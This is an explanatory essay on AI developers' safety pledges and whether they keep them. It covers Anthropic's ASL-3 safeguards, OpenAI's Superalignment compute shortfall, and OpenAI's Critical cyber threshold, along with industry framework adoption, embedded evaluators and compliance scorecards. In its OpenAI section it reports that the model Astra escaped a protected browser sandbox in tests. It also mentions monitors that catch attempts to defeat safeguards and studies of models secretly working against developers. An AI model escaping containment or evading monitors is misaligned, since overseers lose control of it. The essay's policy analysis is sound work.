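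In May 2025, Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards even though it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Nobody knows whether it would have been as cautious if crossing a threshold had meant a long pause, because it rewrote the policy in February 2026, before it had to make that choice.

A harsher consequence for reaching a threshold gives a company more reason to prepare for it, but also more reason to deny having reached it. Karnofsky concludes that goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a 5K, where he would get a better time by trying to beat his own record than the world record. This is sensible advice for getting work done, but a company that promises only what it expects to achieve will leave out any safeguard it considers impractical, however dangerous its models become.

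### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment goal had a deadline, a budget and a prominent leader, but it still gave the team little power. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike said 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

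The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work in reporting that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but executives routinely turned them down. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

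Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or company shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Five said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who returned within days. But one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Leike publicly supported the general picture, writing as he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

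The wording of the pledge made these refusals easier. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute. On the reading most generous to OpenAI, it can count other teams' work and has until July 2027 to deliver. Executives never had to announce that OpenAI was abandoning its pledge, because they could turn down one request for chips at a time.

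The team's end has a more favorable explanation. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization instead of keeping them separate. Altman and Brockman also argued for close testing of the models OpenAI was building, and safety researchers might have more influence over those models if they work alongside the people who train them. But this doesn't explain why the team was short of computing power while it existed.

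The goal did lead to some published research, in which the team had a weaker model supervise a stronger one as a small-scale version of people supervising superintelligence. But most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined Superalignment, so some of this research might have happened anyway. Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to get it a larger share. After he stopped working at OpenAI following the failed attempt to remove Altman, the public pledge was not enough to get the team that share.

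### The Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's goals for cybersecurity were harder to ignore because they affected product launches. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. The framework does not specify those safeguards, so OpenAI would have to write the standard and then judge whether it had met it.

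On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. Because of this uncertainty, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Uncertainty had also prompted action on Opus 4.

The Hugging Face attack had already given OpenAI reason to tighten security, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ties some of the new measures to the threshold. After the attack, OpenAI monitored its most capable models when they used tools in training and tests. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use and required the strictest isolation for Astra. Many projects had yet to meet the isolation requirement on 18 August.

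The monitoring system uses automated detectors to look for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This works as a forcing function because the people who want to continue have to explain the alert. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

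On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. In tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer behind it. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now considered sufficient. When it released Astra later that month, it reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

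The threshold therefore affected a product that OpenAI badly wanted to sell, though OpenAI might have restricted it anyway after the attack. The framework at least gave employees an agreed definition to test against and a rule for what should happen next.

OpenAI soon began launching models rated Critical as ordinary products. In October, it gave that rating to GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it suggested using to process invoices. It released Terra to paying subscribers and outside developers with the protections built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Two more Critical models followed in November. An if-then commitment is supposed to allow release once the required safeguards exist, but the threshold may therefore delay the first model much more than its successors. The safeguards still hindered some legitimate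 uses. OpenAI acknowledged that the November models were less useful than the original Astra for permitted cybersecurity work, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

OpenAI's willingness to declare a Critical model counts against the simplest version of Karnofsky's worry. But the declaration delayed OpenAI by only weeks, and also advertised how capable the model was. One of the November models, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also the first that OpenAI released with a High rating for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging". Under the 2025 framework, that rating requires only a high standard of security. A Critical rating for self-improvement would be a much better test of OpenAI's candor, because OpenAI would have to halt development until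 it had specified adequate safeguards.

### Why some goals had more force than others

| | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard | OpenAI's Superalignment goal | OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Named capability and required safeguards, but staff disagreed about the security standard | A percentage and a deadline, with no agreed way to calculate the percentage | Detailed definition of the capability, with safeguards left for later |
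| Ownership | A Responsible Scaling Officer involved in decisions across the company | Two team leaders who needed executives' approval for computing power | An advisory group recommends, executives decide and a board committee oversees |
| Link to a launch | Safeguards required before release | None | Safeguards required during development and before release |
| Known cost | "Moderate" extra computing and some blocked requests | Far less computing power than promised, according to press reports | Weeks of delay, extra monitoring and a less useful product |

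Superalignment's precise-sounding goal was not enough, because nothing OpenAI wanted to sell depended on its number or its date. If OpenAI had promised not to release its next major model until the team had its full share, each refused request for chips would have put the launch at risk, and executives would have had to choose openly between the product and the pledge. ASL-3 and the Critical threshold gave safety staff more leverage because a product's release depended on the safeguards.

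Three cases can't prove that this link made the difference. ASL-3 and the Critical threshold also dealt with dangers that could embarrass the companies within months, while Superalignment prepared for systems that did not exist yet. The time needed to meet a commitment may matter just as much. Anthropic and OpenAI met the requirements that took months of work or weeks of delay, but Anthropic dropped the implied commitment that might have taken years.

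### What company accounts leave out

Most of what is known about ASL-3 and Astra comes from the companies themselves. The damaging facts about Superalignment came from departing employees and reporters. Without them, the public would have seen only a pledge, some research and a reorganization. Similar failures may have gone unreported at other companies, or elsewhere in these.

Companies also disclose more about models that reached a threshold than about those narrowly judged to fall below it. OpenAI's executives can reject the advisory group's recommendations, but outsiders don't know how often they do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's latest description of the process, says that a model needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage, but only that the advisory group "may" review these decisions.

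What the companies gave up is also hard to judge. Anthropic did not put a number on its "moderate" increase in computing. OpenAI's 20% figure applies only to the work the company monitors, so it doesn't show how much other research OpenAI gave up. OpenAI also did not say when it would have released Astra without the delay.

An independent reviewer with access to original schedules, internal objections and rejected requests could answer some of these questions. The reviewer would find it harder to establish what Anthropic would have built without its policy. Karnofsky's judgment is informed, but he could not observe Anthropic without the policy either.

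## How one company's goal spreads to its rivals

Safeguards at one company do little about the models its competitors are building, so anyone who hopes a stated goal will make the whole industry safer is counting on rivals to copy it. Amodei writes that this hope led to the founding of Anthropic, which he expected to reduce the risk from everyone's AI by setting an example. Rivals have often published something similar to what Anthropic published first. Their reasons are harder to determine, but they matter to anyone planning the next campaign, because writing to a chief executive and organizing an international summit require very different work.

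A goal can spread to a rival in at least five ways. Someone may ask the rival to adopt it, or the rival may copy it to avoid looking bad without one. Employees may bring the idea from another company, or choose their employer because of it. Customers may demand it. Governments may gather the companies and get them all to sign on to it.

| Channel | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Direct request | The company answers the people who asked, and companies nobody asked do nothing |
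| Imitation | The company reuses a rival's structure or wording soon after the rival publishes, before any official deadline |
| Staff | Companies that compete for the same researchers act first, and their recruits mention the practice |
| Customers | Buyers write the practice into contracts, and companies that sell to those buyers adopt it |
| Governments | Companies with little else in common act around a date that officials set |

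Outsiders can check publication dates and wording, but companies keep most of the evidence about staff and customers private. Amodei's claim about recruits, for example, is hard to test because he calls the practice that attracted them only "X". Two companies may also publish similar policies because they had the same advisers, rather than because one copied the other. METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Karnofsky promoted it privately.

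### MIRI's request for alignment plans

In August 2022 OpenAI published a short account of how it hoped to align its models, partly by using AI to help with the research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed with the approach but were glad that OpenAI had written it down. In December they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, in a post written up by their colleague Rob Bensinger. The companies could leave out sensitive details, and the plans could branch where something important was still unknown. MIRI argued that writing a plan makes a company put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice conflicts between them. It also wanted companies to compete to have the most sensible plan.

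Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. MIRI had not shown either of them a draft of the post, and some readers complained that an email might have settled the question. Bensinger replied that expecting critics to check with companies first would prevent a lot of useful criticism. He offered to publicize any reply that proved MIRI wrong.

About three months later, on 7 March 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind posted slides about their alignment team's strategy. The slides committed nobody else at the company. The next day, Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, which is closer to what MIRI had requested. It describes what Anthropic would do if alignment turned out to be easy, difficult or close to impossible. In the last case, the company would try to prove the danger and warn the world. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published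 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a much fuller account than the slides.

The timing fits a response to MIRI, but also other explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT at almost the same time as the challenge, and AI companies suddenly had to explain themselves to a far larger audience. OpenAI issued a statement about AGI in February, and Anthropic published its views six days before releasing Claude. Anthropic would probably have written something similar without being asked. MIRI may have had more influence on the DeepMind researchers, who had already debated Yudkowsky's arguments in public the previous summer. There is no clear evidence that Anthropic or DeepMind acted because of the challenge, and MIRI had no way to penalize a company that ignored it.

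### From one framework to twelve

Frontier safety frameworks spread much further. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. This looks like imitation, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI announced in October that it was writing a policy on risks from its most capable models.

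Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before the next summit, in Seoul. There, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later.

Twelve of these twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six original signatories that had not published one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu. METR looked for nine elements in each policy. The table below gives the date of each company's first framework, but METR's counts are for the versions in force in late 2025.

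| Company | First framework | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | None |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | None |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 | None |
| Naver | June 2024 | 5 | Capability thresholds, security for weights, halting development, full-strength testing |
| Magic | July 2024 | 7 | Halting deployment, full-strength testing |
| Meta, G42, Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 each | None |
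| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 | Halting development |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 6 | Halting development, full-strength testing, testing schedule |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 4 | Capability thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, full-strength testing, testing schedule |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | 5 | Capability thresholds, halting deployment, full-strength testing, testing schedule |

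The dates suggest that governments were the main influence on the later adopters. Six companies published in the month of the Paris summit, and they had little else in common. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells to businesses, G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Meta made most of its money from advertising. They probably didn't all lose recruits or customers to Anthropic in the same few weeks. xAI, Musk's AI company, met the date with a draft, which it finished in August.

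But the summit organizers had existing policies to work from. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already shown that a company could publish such a policy and stay in business, and METR had worked out what should go in it. Officials then asked sixteen companies to do what three were already doing, which gives the wedge argument real support. Nobody can know whether they would have made a similar request if Anthropic had published nothing. METR was already promoting the idea, and the British government had also shown interest.

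### What the later frameworks left out

Companies were most willing to copy the elements that left them free to decide what to do. All twelve policies mention safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven mention protecting model weights. Only eight include conditions for halting development, although the Seoul signatories had promised them. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI signed in Seoul but left them out.

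Even fewer policies (seven) commit the company to testing a model at full strength, which METR calls capability elicitation. A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, so a company that doesn't try hard to get the model's best performance may wrongly conclude that it is below a danger threshold. An if-then commitment is much easier to satisfy without a requirement to test at full strength.

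METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a company could get credit for a weak version. Meta's framework has all nine elements, but its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own adds nothing unique. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so the standard does not loosen as everyone's models improve. xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize", so it could skip them without breaking a commitment.

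The policies also address different dangers. Only six of the twelve list automated AI research as a threat, though by 2026 AI systems that build better AI systems had become one of the main reasons people wanted the industry to slow down. Meta's policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated AI research. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are serious problems but not the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic's policy was written to prevent.

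Some companies went further than Anthropic. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation and misaligned models, which METR did not list among the threats in Anthropic's policy. Magic and xAI rely heavily on numerical test scores, which give outsiders something definite to check. A race to the top should produce improvements like these, although a score is useful only if the company chose a test that measures the danger.

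### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

Amodei tried to start another round of copying in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, the one step that Anthropic took alone. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
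2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators could tell everyone else whether a company was keeping an agreement to slow down, though they would not slow anything down by themselves. Amodei compared them with the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

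Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) quotes Altman's reply the same day that employee-like access was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the direction is correct" but didn't offer to admit evaluators. He pointed to the standards body he had proposed in July, which would resemble FINRA, the organization that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for the body and the federal government would supervise it. Companies would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's evaluators would see more of what happens before a model is finished, but they would depend on the company they were examining for access, which Hassabis's examiners would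 not.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" without saying about what. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would protect people from some misuse, but it wouldn't help if a company lost control of a model it was using internally.

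Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days later. He argued that each company had the responsibility and incentive to work at a safe pace, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, as quoted in Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He has a point, since a company can act cautiously without announcing a goal first. But without a stated goal, outsiders can't tell whether Meta delayed Muse for long enough, or hold it to the same standard next time.

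Zuckerberg supported independent evaluators but did not promise them employee-like access. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that he called them "industry best practice" and said Meta already used them in several areas. This suggests that outside evaluation was becoming a norm, but in a form that required little change at Meta.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. As with the frameworks, a government got signatures from companies that had not matched the first company's pledge. The accord's promise is also less demanding than that pledge, because an outside auditor need not have anything like an employee's access.

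### What the evaluators could see by December

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings but kept the right to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may object publicly to a removal, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

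Other evaluators had less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

These terms were disputed. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. Like MIRI, METR made its request directly, but it had more leverage. Anthropic had publicly promised evaluators and named METR as an example, so a refusal by METR would have embarrassed Anthropic.

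OpenAI began its program a month later. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four assessors:

- Apollo Research would send six people for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers.
- METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.
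- Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire would study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the program did not fulfill Altman's promise. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz thought that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

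Access to employees was another difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. By contrast, Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported. OpenAI responded that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that the industry had no standards yet for such work and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

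Imitation probably explains Altman's promise, because he made it within hours of Amodei's and before the White House accord existed. It explains the eventual program less well, because OpenAI linked the program to the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention what Altman had said in September. The program's terms were also closer to the accord's general promise of independent assessment than to employee-like access. OpenAI was under other pressure by then. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued it the same week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

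In December, Mowshowitz named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to employee-like access, and judged that neither had fully delivered it. Anthropic came closer, but it had chosen the goal itself. Mowshowitz thought that even a well-meaning company finds such access expensive and annoying to provide, because it has intellectual property to protect.

### Companies that competition does not move

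Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objects that a race to the top cannot keep people safe unless every relevant developer takes part. He calls this the adoption problem. Competition may push some companies to be safer, but it doesn't ensure that all of them act safely. He points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, long enough for the industry to release several generations of models. He also wants governments to set a minimum standard.

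Amodei does not claim that the race to the top is enough. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he asked for legislation. He and Adler mainly disagree about how strong the competitive pressure is. Amodei calls it "very strong", and the behavior of the first few companies partly supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks before most others, and both compete with Anthropic for researchers who care about safety. But those companies were also the most likely to act without any pressure from Anthropic, since people worried about AI helped found them.

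The record is much worse for companies further from that group. Most of them waited until the Paris summit to produce policies, and several left out the most demanding elements. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories were missing from METR's list in December 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models alarmed American competitors in early 2025, had never signed the Seoul commitments.

Customers are unlikely to close this gap. Zuckerberg argues that people won't want an agent that ignores their instructions, and this probably does give companies a reason to fix such behavior. But although customers can see when an agent deletes the wrong files, they can't see if the developer tested whether its model would help with biological weapons. They may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards because it refuses fewer requests.

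The importance of getting every company to take part depends on the practice. If one developer gets better at containing its agents, it will cause fewer accidents whatever its rivals do. Safeguards against weapons depend more on other companies, because an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. A limit on the speed of AI progress needs the widest participation. In October, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that coordination fails if one party refuses to comply, and that Meta had become capable enough to be that party.

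By December, rivals had copied part of Amodei's first step, which let them continue at full speed, but had not agreed on the limits in his second. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, even a race to the top joined by every developer would leave them all short of safety.

Adler's minimum standard has begun to appear in law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, whether or not their recruits and customers care. But each developer writes its own framework, so such a law can make a reluctant company adopt one, but not necessarily one as strict as Anthropic's.

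## Whether companies keep their pledges

When a rival copies a safety pledge, safety improves only if the rival keeps it. Outsiders find it much harder to check whether a company kept a pledge than whether it signed one, because most of the promised work happens inside the company. The most thorough check of a single set of AI pledges covers the promises that leading companies made to the White House in 2023. Companies in other industries have made voluntary promises for decades, and researchers have sometimes been able to compare those that signed with those that didn't.

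### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The full text was three pages long, and the White House set up no system for checking compliance.

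In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024, accepting only what a company had published about itself. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

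The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, through a federal institute that tested their models. Scores averaged 35% for red-teaming and 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

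The lowest average, 17%, was for the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues also report this average as 23%, which gives Palantir full marks instead of zero. The scorers thought Palantir did not develop frontier models and so had nothing to protect.

### From a promise to a score

One of the three indicators for weight security concerns insider threats, such as an employee stealing the weights. The companies had promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program" that matched the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. The scorers looked for published evidence that each company had such a program and that it covered the company's AI models.

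Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy lists an insider risk program among its security measures. OpenAI did not, because the scorers found no evidence of one. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers but had published nothing showing that it used the service to protect its own AI, so it also scored zero. Anthropic earned another point for describing how it secures its weights, but none for limiting access to employees who need it. It got two of the three points for weight security, or 67%. Across all 30 indicators it got 24 points, or 80%.

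The pledge called for a "robust" program, but the score shows only that Anthropic said it had one. Nobody tested whether the program would catch a thief. OpenAI might have had a better program and not disclosed it, since describing defenses can help attackers get past them.

Wang and colleagues count undisclosed compliance as failure throughout their study. This is a problem because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that at least one company met each security indicator using public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without helping attackers.

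Other scores are too generous. Labeling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce images or sound and got all four points by default. By a rough count, these default points make up one in eight of all the points in the study. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

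The study also scores each company only once, after signing, so a company gets credit for anything it was already doing. OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and Adobe and Microsoft had helped found the main coalition for labeling digital content in 2021. The pledge could therefore have caused very little of what earned OpenAI its 83%. Low scores don't prove that a company broke its promise, because the July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and a company that never built one arguably had no obligations under it.

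### Why the early signers scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

These are almost the same comparison, because all six members of the Forum also signed in July. The one early signer outside it, Inflection, scored only 37%. Its low score may not mean that belonging to the Forum matters more than signing early, because Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, leaving few people to write safety documents.

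Extra time explains little of the difference between the groups, since the early signers had a head start of only two months and both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues think the commitments suited the early signers' businesses better. This is plausible because the July text used GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models made by the early signers as its benchmark, and officials then asked for much the same from companies like Salesforce, which mostly sells business software. Many early signers were also larger and had more people to do the work and write about it.

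Forum membership could also directly earn a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a group that shares information about risks. Those points are worth about 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. The Forum may also have improved its members' behavior, since it publishes guidance on putting safety frameworks into practice. But its founding companies already led the field and had promised to cooperate on safety, so their scores don't measure how much the Forum changed them.

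### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader and more recent comparison. The Institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Outside experts do the grading, although some of them have also campaigned on the issue.

For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. The evidence came from company documents, press reports and a survey that five companies answered. Seven reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

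The table adds grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and from the edition published that winter. A score of 4 is an A, and 2 is a C.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
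| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies in both summer editions improved over the year, but none by more than about a quarter of a grade. Since the winter edition, four companies had fallen and only Meta had risen. OpenAI's drop may not mean much, because the same score appears as a C in the 2026 report's scorecard and a C+ in its text. A company's grade could also change even if its behavior hadn't, because the Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use.

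xAI's fall is too large to explain so easily. It failed to return the survey for the first time, and reviewers criticized reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make nude images of others, including children. They also found no procedure connecting xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

The grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail. But a few of the Future of Life Institute's findings do compare promises with conduct. Reviewers found that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. The mismatch was worst at Meta, which had a reasonable policy but was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing the company. Reviewers also concluded that Anthropic,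 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

The Index also relies on what companies disclose. The Institute assumes that their official reports are true, and it does not grade how well they protect their model weights because they publish so little about it. Companies may also be disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much developers reveal about their models. Its average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Some of this drop comes from new questions and newly included companies. IBM got the highest score, 95, although it had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, so a high transparency score does not show that a company has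 kept its safety pledges.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The main American chemical association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a program of principles and codes on pollution, accident prevention and communication with neighbors. Every member had to adopt it, but members assessed their own progress, and the association had no real penalty for those that ignored the codes.

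US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year, whether or not their owners have joined Responsible Care, so researchers could test the program's results. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used these reports to follow about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

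Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). After adjusting statistically for differences between firms that joined Responsible Care and firms that didn't, they estimated that the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year. This may be because the program's good reputation protected members from closer scrutiny.

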